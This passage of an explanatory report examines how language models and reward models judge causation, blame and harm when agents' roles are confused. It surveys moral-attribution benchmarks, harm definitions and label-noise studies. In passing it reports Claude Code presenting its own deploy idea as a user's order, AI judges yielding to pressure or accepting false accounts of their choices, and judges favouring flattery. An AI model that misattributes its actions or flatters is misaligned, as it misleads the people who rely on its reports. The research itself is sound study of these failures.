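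Duties also leave room for disagreement when everyone agrees on the roles. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of their incidents.

"Roles come first" is slightly misleading, because the verdict depends on the roles but an investigator doesn't have to establish them first. The investigator can calculate that the loss depended on one missing check before finding out whose check it was. In the road example, the investigator could score each task and look up the contractors' names at the end.

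This shortcut works only if the swap doesn't change the structure of the event. "The Reviewer overruled the Worker" and "the Worker overruled the Reviewer" differ in more than names, because a Reviewer's refusal is supposed to stop a command, while a Worker's doubts may not. A judge who confuses these sentences will get the equations wrong as well as the names.

### Right verdicts from wrong descriptions

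Later steps cannot repair a swap of roles if they use only the judge's description of what happened. Suppose the Planner chose the wrong table in one accident and the Worker did in another. A judge that misreads the first may describe both the same way. Any reasoning based only on that description will then reach the same verdict on both, however sophisticated its ethics. Since the accidents call for different verdicts, at least one will be wrong.

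A judge that confuses who did what can still assign blame correctly. Planners usually choose the tables, so a model that mixed up the names might blame the Planner because planners tend to be at fault in such cases. Like a reader who ignores grammar and always picks the likelier doer, such a judge will usually be right, but it will wrongly blame the Planner whenever the Worker caused the accident.

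So a judge can reach a correct verdict without tracking roles, but must track them to be reliable, if "reliable" means that it would also have judged the case correctly with the parties' roles reversed. Agreement with human verdicts doesn't establish that a judge is reliable in this sense. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that newer language models agreed more closely with people overall but weighed the individual factors behind a judgment quite differently from people.

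In some cases, an agent can also attribute blame reliably without knowing the roles. If a disk fails and nobody could have prevented it, for example, no one is to blame, regardless of who instructed whom.

A more practical objection is that accident files usually record the same event more than once. The Planner's summary may have the names backwards, while the database log shows which account ran the command. Suppose the summary swaps the names in one case in 20 and the log in one in 100, and that these errors are independent. The two records will then contradict each other in 5.9% of cases. An investigator who looks into every contradiction can reduce unnoticed swaps from 5%, using the summary alone, to the 0.05% of cases in which both records are wrong.

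This depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the software builds its log from the Planner's messages, the two records may agree only because one is a copy of the other. Someone may also tamper with the records. Du and Chen inserted forged entries into unsigned logs and framed an innocent party in all 450 trials. When every message carried a digital signature, the forgeries failed verification and did not change the verdicts.

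A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. The Planner could sign a statement that the table holds test data even if it didn't. Du and Chen simulated another 600 incidents in which insiders with valid signatures arranged events so that a party that followed every rule became a genuine cause of the harm, with a responsibility of 1. The system still found that party not culpable each time, because it had broken no duty. The results are encouraging, but Du and Chen designed the accidents and the duties themselves, and real ones will be messier.

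The database log corrects the swap because it is a separate source for who did what. The premise should therefore be that no later step can correct a swap without new information about the roles. This is a reason to give an AI judge access to the original records, since more elaborate instructions about fairness would not help it notice that a summary has the names reversed.

Even when everyone's role is identified correctly, a party's degree of responsibility can remain undecided. In a longer version of the road plan, Alechina and colleagues give the surfacing contractor an additional task that must be done before the cables are laid. The surfacing contractor does neither of its jobs, so the cable contractor cannot start. Everyone knows who was supposed to do what and who failed to do it, but nobody can observe whether the cable contractor would have turned up. Its responsibility is 0 if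 it would have and 1/3 if it would not. The researchers suggest presuming that a party was willing to do its job unless there is explicit evidence that it wasn't.

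## How models judge cause and blame

Under the formal definitions, the Planner, the Reviewer and the Worker each bear full responsibility for the customer's lost orders. Most people would want to know other facts before blaming anyone, such as whether the Worker could have refused or whether the Reviewer had time to look inside the table. Psychologists have studied how people weigh such facts, and researchers now use the psychologists' theories and stories to test language models.

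### From cause to blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* summarizes two influential predecessors of the path model of Malle and colleagues. In Bernard Weiner's model, to judge responsibility, an observer first decides whether the cause lay in the person or in the situation. If it lay in the person, the observer considers whether the person could have controlled it, and then looks for mitigating circumstances. If a faulty screen showed the Reviewer the wrong table, the cause lies mostly in the situation and the Reviewer bears little responsibility.

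In Kelly Shaver's model of blame, an observer first rules out an impersonal cause, such as a failing disk, and then asks whether the person foresaw the harm, intended it and acted without coercion. A justification or an excuse can still reduce the blame, so a person can be responsible for a harm without deserving much blame.

Malle and colleagues propose that observers judge blame for an intentional act by the agent's reasons, and for an unintentional one by whether the agent could have prevented it. New information can move an observer from one path to the other. If a message showed that the Planner wanted the customer's orders gone, observers would consider its reasons, and its failure to check the table would hardly matter.

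Much therefore depends on whether the observer sees the harm as intentional. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good, even if the person who caused it cared equally little about both. Philosophers call this the Knobe effect. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested for it in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused the deaths.

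The versions trained only to predict words rated good and bad side effects as similarly intentional. After further training, all three models rated the bad ones as more intentional. This difference disappeared when the researchers copied the earlier version's activity into a single critical layer of the later one. The earlier versions may have been poor at using the scale, in which case the copying could have removed some competence along with the bias. But who did what is clear in every scenario, so a model's ratings of intention can change while it still gets the roles right.

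### An early comparison with people

Nie and colleagues built their 2023 test, MoCa, from 206 stories in 24 cognitive science papers, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. The question was whether someone or something caused an outcome in 144 of the stories, and whether an act was morally permissible in the other 62.

One story involves a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Suzy is riding it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. It needed the weight of both children to break, so the but-for test treats them alike, but people tend to say that Billy caused it. The original papers had varied details like this one to see which of them changed people's answers:

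| Stories about cause | Stories about permissibility |
|---|---|
| Were all the events necessary, or was one enough? | Was the harm a means or a side effect? |
| Was the person aware of what might happen? | Did the person use physical force? |
| Was the norm a rule or just a usual pattern? | Would the harm have happened anyway? |
| Was the event normal or abnormal? | Did the person benefit, or only others? |
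| Did the person act or fail to act? | Did the act affect the source of the danger or its victims? |
| Did the event come early or late? | |

GPT-4 agreed with people most often, on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. The researchers counted a story as ambiguous if people were split nearly evenly, so there were three possible answers. These scores are low. Always answering "no" would have matched people on 35% of the causal stories, and always answering "ambiguous" would have matched them on 47% of the moral ones, more than GPT-4 did.

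The researchers also estimated how much weight people and models gave to each detail:

weight = average chance of "yes" with the detail − average chance of "yes" without it

People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. One of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-003, relied on abnormality even more than people did, while the smallest models ignored it. People tended to pick events that broke a rule as causes, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT favoured events that broke a usual pattern. People also judged harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model clearly did. These models are long out of date, but comparing how each factor affects judgments is still useful, because two judges can reach the same verdict equally often for different reasons.

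### Which event was the cause

More recent tests focus on actual causes. In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,093 stories, most of which GPT-4o had rewritten from a smaller set. In one, Janet is responsible for oiling a factory's machines and forgets. Kate, who works in human resources and knows how to oil them, notices and does nothing. A machine breaks down. The test's expected answer is that Kate's failure to oil it caused the breakdown, because her inaction was deliberate, even though oiling it wasn't her job. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking by normality would more naturally single out Janet.

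When asked to answer yes or no, seven ordinary models were right 59 to 65% of the time. Two models that reason at length before answering, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, scored only 55% and 57%. Always answering "yes" would score 54%. People also found the questions hard, and four who answered 100 of them averaged 65.75%. The answers in the original set came from majority votes, so a 51–49 split in favor of "yes" was recorded as "yes", and anyone who sided with the 49% was marked wrong.

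The models did better when Zhang and colleagues broke the task into steps. The model first listed the events, then judged whether each one was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm and whether it was intentional. A fixed procedure turned these judgments into an answer. GPT-4's score rose from 64% to 72%, and GPT-4o's from 59% to 68%. The comparison favours this method somewhat, because the researchers had used the same procedure to check the answers to the rewritten stories.

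A smaller test used neuron diagrams, in which philosophers draw events as circles that trigger or block one another. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models gave 20 correct answers out of 25 on one set. The paper also describes a case of preemption, in which A poisons a victim's coffee and B would have done so if A had failed. ChatGPT correctly named A's act as the actual cause, but then wrongly called it a "but-for" cause, the legal term for a cause without which the harm would not have happened. The victim would have died anyway. A score based only on the final answer would miss this mistake.

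*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same criticism of such scores. It reports that models are very accurate at choosing a likely cause in a text of a few sentences, but much worse at rating several causes of different strengths in a long one. It also describes two opposite errors: GPT models tended to identify causes where there were none, while Qwen models sometimes answered that information was missing when it was in the text. If a log shows the Planner sending a message and a backup then failing, a model prone to the first error might blame the Planner for the failure, while a model prone to the second might refuse to connect the Planner to anything.

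### Responsibility and blame in 32 models

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* tested 32 models on 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. About five in eight concern invented scenarios based on classic psychology experiments. The rest concern real conflicts, rewritten with fictional names, from an online forum where users vote on who was in the wrong. Each question asks either how much responsibility or how much blame one person should bear, and the possible answers are "no", "low", "medium" and "high".

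In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader picks building A and orders a soldier to fire. The strike injures workers who are cleaning inside.

| | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered a strike | yes | yes | no |
| Chose building A | no | yes | no |
| Knew about the workers | no | yes | yes |

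All three contributed to the injuries. The general started the chain of events without knowing the danger, and the soldier was under orders, though he knew about it. Only the platoon leader knowingly chose the occupied building. A judge that mixed up the general and the platoon leader would attribute that choice to the general.

Two experts in social psychology, working separately, supplied the answers counted as correct. They agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions, and the researchers removed the rest. The remaining answers are still the opinions of two people. A model that assigns the soldier "medium" blame where both experts chose "low" may just take a stricter view of obeying orders. The researchers warn against treating the experts' answers as the only correct moral judgments.

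They scored the models in two ways. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the experts' label. Rank correlation measures whether a model puts the people in a scenario in the same order as the experts did. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of people and *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks. Take the usual ranking for the deleted table, with the Planner first, the Reviewer second and the Worker third. A judge that exchanges the Planner and the Reviewer gets 0.5, and one that exchanges the Planner and the Worker gets −1. A judge that puts everyone one level too high still gets 1, although its accuracy is zero.

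Grok-4.3 had the best overall results, with 58.00% accuracy and a rank correlation of 0.627. Across all 32 models, accuracy was higher for responsibility than for blame (43.1% against 39.8%), but rank correlation was higher for blame (0.400 against 0.348), so models were better at judging who deserved more blame than at judging how much blame each deserved. The test included several of the big companies' smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, but not their strongest ones, which may well agree with the experts more often.

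Some much simpler methods came surprisingly close to the average model:

| Method | Accuracy on responsibility | Accuracy on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 32 models | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Small text classifier trained on the experts' labels | 43.5% | 31.6% |
| Rule based on attribution theory | 33.5% | 46.9% |
| Best model | 56.9% (GPT-5-mini) | 60.0% (Grok-4.3) |

Always choosing the commonest label would score 40.9% on responsibility. The researchers also tried random guessing and a keyword search.

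The rule was given facts that the models had to infer: whether each person acted deliberately and freely, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it and had a duty to do so. Even so, its answers differed from the experts' on more than half of the blame questions. The rule is crude and treats missing information as a "no", but the result shows that someone can have the relevant facts right and disagree with the experts because they combine those facts differently.

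Larger models did better. Among the 23 open-source models, size on a logarithmic scale accounted for 77% of the variation in accuracy and 81% of the variation in rank correlation. Newer training also seems to help, as three successive Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 38%, 42% and 48% on responsibility. Asking models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 43.1%, but asking them to review their first answer made no difference.

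Models did worst on some of the scenarios that most resemble the deleted table. Grok-4.3's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.665 when the people had no special relationship, but 0.320 when one gave orders to another. Its correlation for blame fell less, from 0.757 to about 0.65. Each scenario has only two or three people, so misplacing one changes the correlation a lot, but the average covers dozens of scenarios. The scores fit two possible explanations. The model may have trouble tracking both the command and its execution, or it may apply a different rule for how responsibility passes down a chain of command.

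### Which facts the models use

The researchers then looked inside five small models (1 to 8 billion parameters). They trained probes to read the same five facts from the hidden state just before the model gave its verdict. They tested the probes on types of scenario missing from the training data, such as traffic accidents or military strikes, so that the probes couldn't succeed merely by recognizing familiar stories.

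Intention and obligation were the easiest to read, with accuracy approaching 90% in the three largest models (guessing would give 50%). "Intention" means that the person acted deliberately, not that they wanted the harm. Foreknowledge was harder to read, and results for voluntariness and control varied between models. Most of this information was present at the end of the question, before the model had written any reasoning.

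The researchers also used steering to check whether the models relied on these facts. If they did, strengthening the signal for "had a duty to prevent this", for example, should increase blame, and weakening it should reduce blame. A fact passed if more than half of the verdicts moved in the expected direction, compared with both the unedited model and two control edits of the same size. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Control passed only at a few isolated layers.

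Foreknowledge affected judgments of both responsibility and blame in the Llama models, but only responsibility in the Qwen models. This is odd, because ignorance usually reduces blame more than responsibility. If an investigator relied on such a model, it might blame the Worker too much for a danger the Worker couldn't have foreseen. But the edit may just have been too weak to change the Qwen models' judgments of blame, and these small models agreed with the experts much less often than the best models did.

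### Mistaken roles or different moral weights

A model that blames the Worker more than people do may have misread the file and concluded that the Worker chose the table. It may also have understood the file and judged that anyone who runs a destructive command should check it first.

Nie and colleagues made a small attempt to distinguish the two. They took 20 stories, ten causal and ten moral, on which each of four models had disagreed with people, and asked the model to explain its answer. They counted the explanations that got the story's facts wrong, for instance by saying a character did something they hadn't.

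| Model | Facts wrong, causal stories | Facts wrong, moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude-v1 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

When the weakest model disagreed about causes, it had usually misdescribed the story. GPT-4 also disagreed, even though it described every story correctly. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only 80 explanations. A model may also have read a story less accurately when it reached its verdict than its later explanation suggests.

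The step-by-step method of Zhang and colleagues gives a firmer figure, because the model has to list the events before judging them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 4.5% of the possible causes and 8.3% of the outcomes. The stories have 2.39 possible causes on average, so missed events could explain wrong answers in at most 19% of the stories (2.39 × 4.5% + 8.3%), even if each one were in a different story and led to a wrong answer. The model got 29% of the stories wrong, so at least a third of its errors must have another source, such as misjudging whether an event was necessary or broke a norm. These errors need not reflect a moral difference, since whether an event was necessary is a question of fact.

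The clearest evidence of different moral weights comes from medicine. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models stories in which two patients need the same kidney, and one of them drank heavily, smoked or took drugs. Counting models with and without extended reasoning separately, they compared 19 versions with people from an earlier study. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42.

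People and models disagreed about what should follow from the patient's responsibility. About 68% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models did so in only 9% of cases with extended reasoning and 25% without, and usually chose at random instead. They were also less willing than people to say that the patient was at fault for not getting the kidney. When a model rated the patient as highly responsible and still chose at random, its written reasoning usually acknowledged the responsibility but treated acting on it as unfair.

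The two patients in these stories are hard to confuse, so mistaken roles are an unlikely explanation. Allocating a kidney isn't the same as assigning blame, but the models' answers about fault showed the same pattern. The models were also much more lenient than people towards patients who couldn't have known about the risk. Hosseini and colleagues don't call any of this an error, and many people would agree with the models.

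Other disagreements seem to come from how a conflict is told, rather than from the facts or a settled moral view. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had another model rewrite 2,939 conflicts from the same online forum, and asked four models who was at fault. Changing or removing a trivial detail altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were given the same text again. Retelling the conflict from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

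Two people checked a sample of 100 rewritten conflicts and found that the central conflict was always the same. But the third-person versions replaced "I" with "the main person", which may have made it harder for models to keep track of who was who. The instructions were also changed to suit each version, and in a separate experiment, changing only the instructions altered many verdicts. If a model gives different verdicts on the same events, its reading of the events or the moral weights it applies must have changed, but the experiment doesn't show which.

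To find out, a researcher could ask who did what as well as who is to blame, and then repeat both questions with the roles swapped:

| Who did what | Blame after the swap | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | any result | the model has misread the roles, or can't report them |
| right | stays with the same name | the model has the roles but doesn't use them |
| right | moves to the other name, but differs from people's judgment | the model weighs the facts differently |

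None of these studies does all of this. MoCa comes closest, with its 80 explanations, but it has no swapped versions. The healthcare study has separate questions about responsibility and its consequences, but its roles are too easy to test anything. The 32-model study has the most suitable scenarios, and its steering method could also be applied to roles. If changing a model's internal record of who chose building A moved the blame from the platoon leader to the general, that would be direct evidence that its verdict depends on the roles.

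## Who was harmed, and what a reward model learns

To judge the deletion of the table, an investigator also has to know who lost what. The customer lost live orders. But suppose a failing disk would have destroyed the same table an hour later. The customer lost all those orders compared with what they had before the deletion, but only an hour's use of them compared with what would have happened without it. A definition of harm therefore has to state which comparison it uses.

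### Worse off than what?

Philosophers most often define harm by asking whether the person would have been better off without the act. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. They begin with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients, and two treatments for it:

- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway.
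- Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%.

With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so it harms one patient in ten. Survival rates alone can't explain why doctors prefer Treatment 1.

The formula compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment:

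harm = Σ P(*y*′) × max(0, U(*y*′) − U(*y*))

Here *y* is the actual outcome, *y*′ is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P(*y*′) is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened. U measures how good an outcome is for the person concerned. The "max" stops cases where the default action would have left the person worse off from cancelling out losses. A matching formula counts those cases as benefits.

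Suppose the default action is to leave the table alone, and the customer's utility is 1 with the orders and 0 without them. Deleting the table then does a harm of 1. If a backup restores enough to raise the customer's utility to 0.6, the harm is 0.4. The Worker's degree of responsibility is 1 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how bad the loss was.

Other attempts to define harm have run into so many counterexamples that the philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think that a better definition of cause removes most of the trouble. They use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms a person if:

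- the person ends up below the default level; and
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has Halpern's meaning, so Worker A's deletion harms the customer even though Worker B would have deleted the table a moment later. Beckers and colleagues call the harm "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have left the person worse off.

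The default level separates harming someone from merely failing to help. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but the same act does not harm a waiter in European countries where nobody expects one.

The two kinds of default can lead to different verdicts. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient who then has a very rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the formula compares the doctor's act with itself and finds no harm. Similarly, if the Worker's default is to run any approved command, the formula finds that the Worker harmed nobody, although the orders are gone. Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition finds harm in some harmless acts and is practical to compute only in very simple models. An investigator who uses their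 formula can avoid the problem in the doctor example by taking "do nothing" as the default. Making duty the default settles part of the question of blame before anyone has measured the harm.

### A place for the victim

Both definitions require an act and a person whose well-being counts. The same deletion can have a harm of 1 for the customer and 0 for someone who never used the table.

When each of two parties could have hurt the other, a role swap changes who fills the victim's place. Suppose a landlord threatens a tenant, who is then afraid to go home, and put the harm at 0.5:

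| Description | Harm to the tenant | Harm to the landlord | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord threatened the tenant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The tenant threatened the landlord | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total harm is the same in both sentences, so a filter that scores only how much harm a text describes can be perfectly accurate and give them the same score. That may be enough to flag a conversation, but not to decide which of the two people to ban. In practice the amount of harm might also differ, since the tenant has nowhere else to live and the landlord probably does. A judge that mixed up their roles would then get the amount wrong too.

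### Self-defence

Sam swings a bottle at Alex. Alex pushes Sam away, and Sam falls and breaks a wrist.

By both definitions, Alex harmed Sam, whose wrist would be fine if Alex had not pushed. The harm is even strict, because strictness depends only on whether the alternative would have been worse for Sam, not on what the bottle would have done to Alex.

The closest case in Beckers and colleagues is a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more. This is harm but not strict harm, so the manufacturer can argue that the car was right to do it. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both the fence and the stationary car. If the model of the accident includes that option, the harm is strict. Unlike the self-driving car, which injured Bob to spare him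 a worse injury, Alex hurt Sam for Alex's own benefit.

Richens and colleagues discuss two stories. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before Eve, a better thief, can steal $2 from him. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him, but not by shooting him. Yet the two stories have the same causal structure, and Richens and colleagues give their outcomes the same utilities.

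They respond by distinguishing two measures. Direct harm keeps Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so she does nothing to Bob, and it equals 1 in both stories. Total harm lets Eve do what she would have done without Alice, and it equals 0 in both. They use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired to stop Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing between causal paths gives the modeller too much freedom to get the desired result. They have a point, since the choice here depends on Alice's purpose, which isn't in the equations.

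Alex's defence likewise has to come from outside the calculation of harm. It seems clearer to say that Alex harmed Sam and had a good reason, which is how Malle and colleagues would treat it. One could instead set a lower default level for people who are attacking someone, so that Sam's broken wrist no longer counts as harm, but Sam would still be injured.

Alex's reason for pushing Sam depends on who swung the bottle. If a judge swaps the names only in the sentence about the bottle, Alex attacks Sam with it and then pushes Sam over. The push does the same harm, but Alex can no longer claim self-defence. A judge can therefore measure the injury perfectly and still blame the victim of the original attack, because the fact that decides blame is in a different sentence from the injury.

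### A threat in quotation marks

Suppose a user asks how to get a restraining order against an ex-partner who sent the message "I know where you live". The threat reaches the model in text with the chat role "user", but the user is its target. Philosophers distinguish between using words, as the ex-partner did, and mentioning them, as the user does.

The definitions of harm work well in this case. Sending the threat left the user worse off, but quoting it to an assistant leaves nobody worse off than not quoting it. To reach this result, a model has to attribute the quoted words to the ex-partner. If the user had written "I texted my ex" instead of "My ex texted me", they would be admitting that they sent the threat.

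*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* warns that models could wrongly blame victims in mental health and healthcare settings and lead moderation systems to treat victims as violators. It cites other research for these dangers and doesn't measure how often a moderation system punishes the person who reported the abuse. The models' modest scores on blame make such mistakes plausible but don't establish how often they happen.

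The right response can also depend on roles that the text leaves out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a question about the tactics of people who prey on children, which either a predator or a worried parent might ask. In another example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who wants one to kill a sister. A user who writes that a sister is whittling a knife to kill *them* uses much the same words but urgently needs help, and a model that confused the two cases would refuse to help the victim.

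### Harm through someone else's choice

The constitution also compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who then breaks into a house. Anthropic considers the locksmith who breaks in more culpable, though the teacher may have done wrong too.

The basic definitions of harm don't make this distinction. If the student could not have broken in without the class, both the class and the burglary left the homeowner worse off. The measure of direct harm does separate them. If we hold the burglary fixed and remove the class, the homeowner still loses everything, so the direct harm of teaching is 0. The total harm of teaching is the whole loss.

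Anthropic bases two general rules on comparisons like this. It considers direct harm worse than harm that a third party freely does with Claude's help. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what Claude does unprompted than for what a user or operator asked it to do. The comparison for the second rule is a financial adviser, who is more culpable for moving a client's money into bad investments on their own initiative than for doing so on the client's instructions.

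Other factors include how likely, severe and widespread the harm is, whether the information is freely available anyway, and whether the only person at risk has consented. If someone gives Claude false context to get its help, at least part of the responsibility for the harm shifts to that person.

Anthropic wrote these rules to guide Claude's own decisions, not its verdicts on others, but they can be tried on the deleted table:

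| | Planner | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the table on its own initiative | yes | no |
| Deleted the table directly | no | yes |
| Relied on another party's false description | no | yes |

The direct deletion counts against the Worker, and the other two facts count against the Planner. The constitution gives no numerical weights and leaves Claude to judge how to balance these facts, so a reader could accept every rule and still dispute the verdict. But a model that swaps the Planner and the Worker applies every rule to the wrong party.

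Mistakes about who said what have a similar effect. When Claude Code told itself to deploy Gareth Dwyer's draft and then attributed the order to him, it treated its own idea as his instruction. A model that makes this mistake will apply the laxer standard for instructed actions to actions it thought of itself.

Such confusions can also get into training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly to train its models, including to rank responses. The person or model ranking them has to recognize which response describes the parties correctly.

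### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. To train it, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, with a label that marks the better one. The standard formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also use, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

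P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

This is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A gap of 1 point gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.94 gives 0.95.

During training, the reward model adjusts its scores to make the recorded preferences more probable. If people preferred A, the usual method pushes the gap upward with a strength of 1 − P(A preferred to B). The push is 0.5 when the scores are equal and only 0.05 when the gap has reached 2.94. Now consider two answers to the question of who chose the table:

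- The Planner told the Worker which table to delete.
- The Worker told the Planner which table to delete.

A label pushes the reward model to separate them even if it starts by scoring them equally, unless it can't tell them apart. In that case, any adjustment that raises one score raises the other by the same amount, and the gap stays at zero.

Full blindness of this kind is unlikely, but partial blindness is plausible. Many reward models calculate the score from the hidden state *h* at the end of the answer, using a list of weights *w*, so the gap between the scores of answers A and B is *w* · (*h*(A) − *h*(B)). Denning and colleagues found that swapping the roles barely changed the final hidden state in some older models. When the two hidden states are that similar, the reward model needs large weights in the direction in which they differ, or changes in its earlier layers, to produce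 a useful gap. It will learn these only from pairs in which the roles decide which answer is better. If length or tone predicts most of the other labels, the model can fit the data fairly well without learning much about roles.

Developers then use the reward model's scores to train another model, usually without showing it the original labels. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the new model gets the same reward whether it accuses the Worker or the Planner, so this comparison doesn't teach it to choose the right one. It may still choose correctly because of what it learned earlier.

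### When labels point the wrong way

The people who label the answers can misread the roles too. Suppose that careful readers would prefer the correct answer 95% of the time, but that 20% of the labels come out reversed. The reward model then sees a preference of

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

and learns a gap of ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.21 points, instead of 2.94.

| Labels reversed | Preference in the data | Gap learned |
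|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the correct answer still gets the higher score, so a test that only checks which answer scores higher won't detect the errors. But the size of the gap matters when the answers also differ in other ways. If better formatting is worth 1.5 points, a better-formatted answer that blames the wrong party still scores below the correct answer when the gap is 2.94 points, but scores above it when the gap is 1.21.

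Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a similar pattern in practice. Wu trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on a public collection of preferences and randomly reversed up to half of the labels. The average gap halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. (In the calculation above, it halves at about 15%, which depends on the initial preference of 0.95.) Accuracy hardly changed at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when a tenth of the labels were reversed.

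Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the winners with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were wrong, the winners were no better than answers picked at random. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the results were steadily improving.

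Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the same number on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Answers that differ only in who did what to whom look so alike that they probably belong with the close pairs, where labeling errors do the most damage.

Another of Wu's experiments tested whether people would notice that a label was wrong. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. Four times per participant, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these switches. One participant had picked an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which states that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

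The experiment suggests that asking labelers to justify their choices is a poor way to catch mistakes. It doesn't show how often people mislabel a role swap, because Wu switched whole answers rather than the roles inside them, and participants couldn't see both answers side by side on the second page.

AI judges usually rejected false claims about what they had chosen, but they often gave way when pressed to change their minds. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some seem to have relied on rereading their own reasons. When DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only its choice, it accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind, the typical model gave way in about 91%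 of cases.

### What else earns a high score

Reward models also pick up preferences that few people share. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters gave higher scores to answers with more length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to contain more of it, then rewrite the results into plainer versions, so that both answers in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each pair.

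The reward models' choices differed from the majority choice of these people in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half of those about jargon and vagueness. People slightly disliked the added features overall (a correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while a strong reward model favored them (+0.36). The training data may partly explain this difference. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, the people who labeled the data chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time.

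A role swap doesn't change an answer's length, lists or jargon, so these features can't help a reward model spot one. Two of the other preferences, for vagueness and flattery, could make a reward model worse at judging blame. An answer such as "There were communication problems between the agents" names nobody, so it can't blame the wrong agent. A reward model that favours vague answers may score it above an answer that correctly identifies the Planner. A reward model that favours flattery could prefer the user's account of a quarrel. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and the models preferred the more flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These effects on blame are inferred from tests on general questions, in which no answer assigned blame for an accident.

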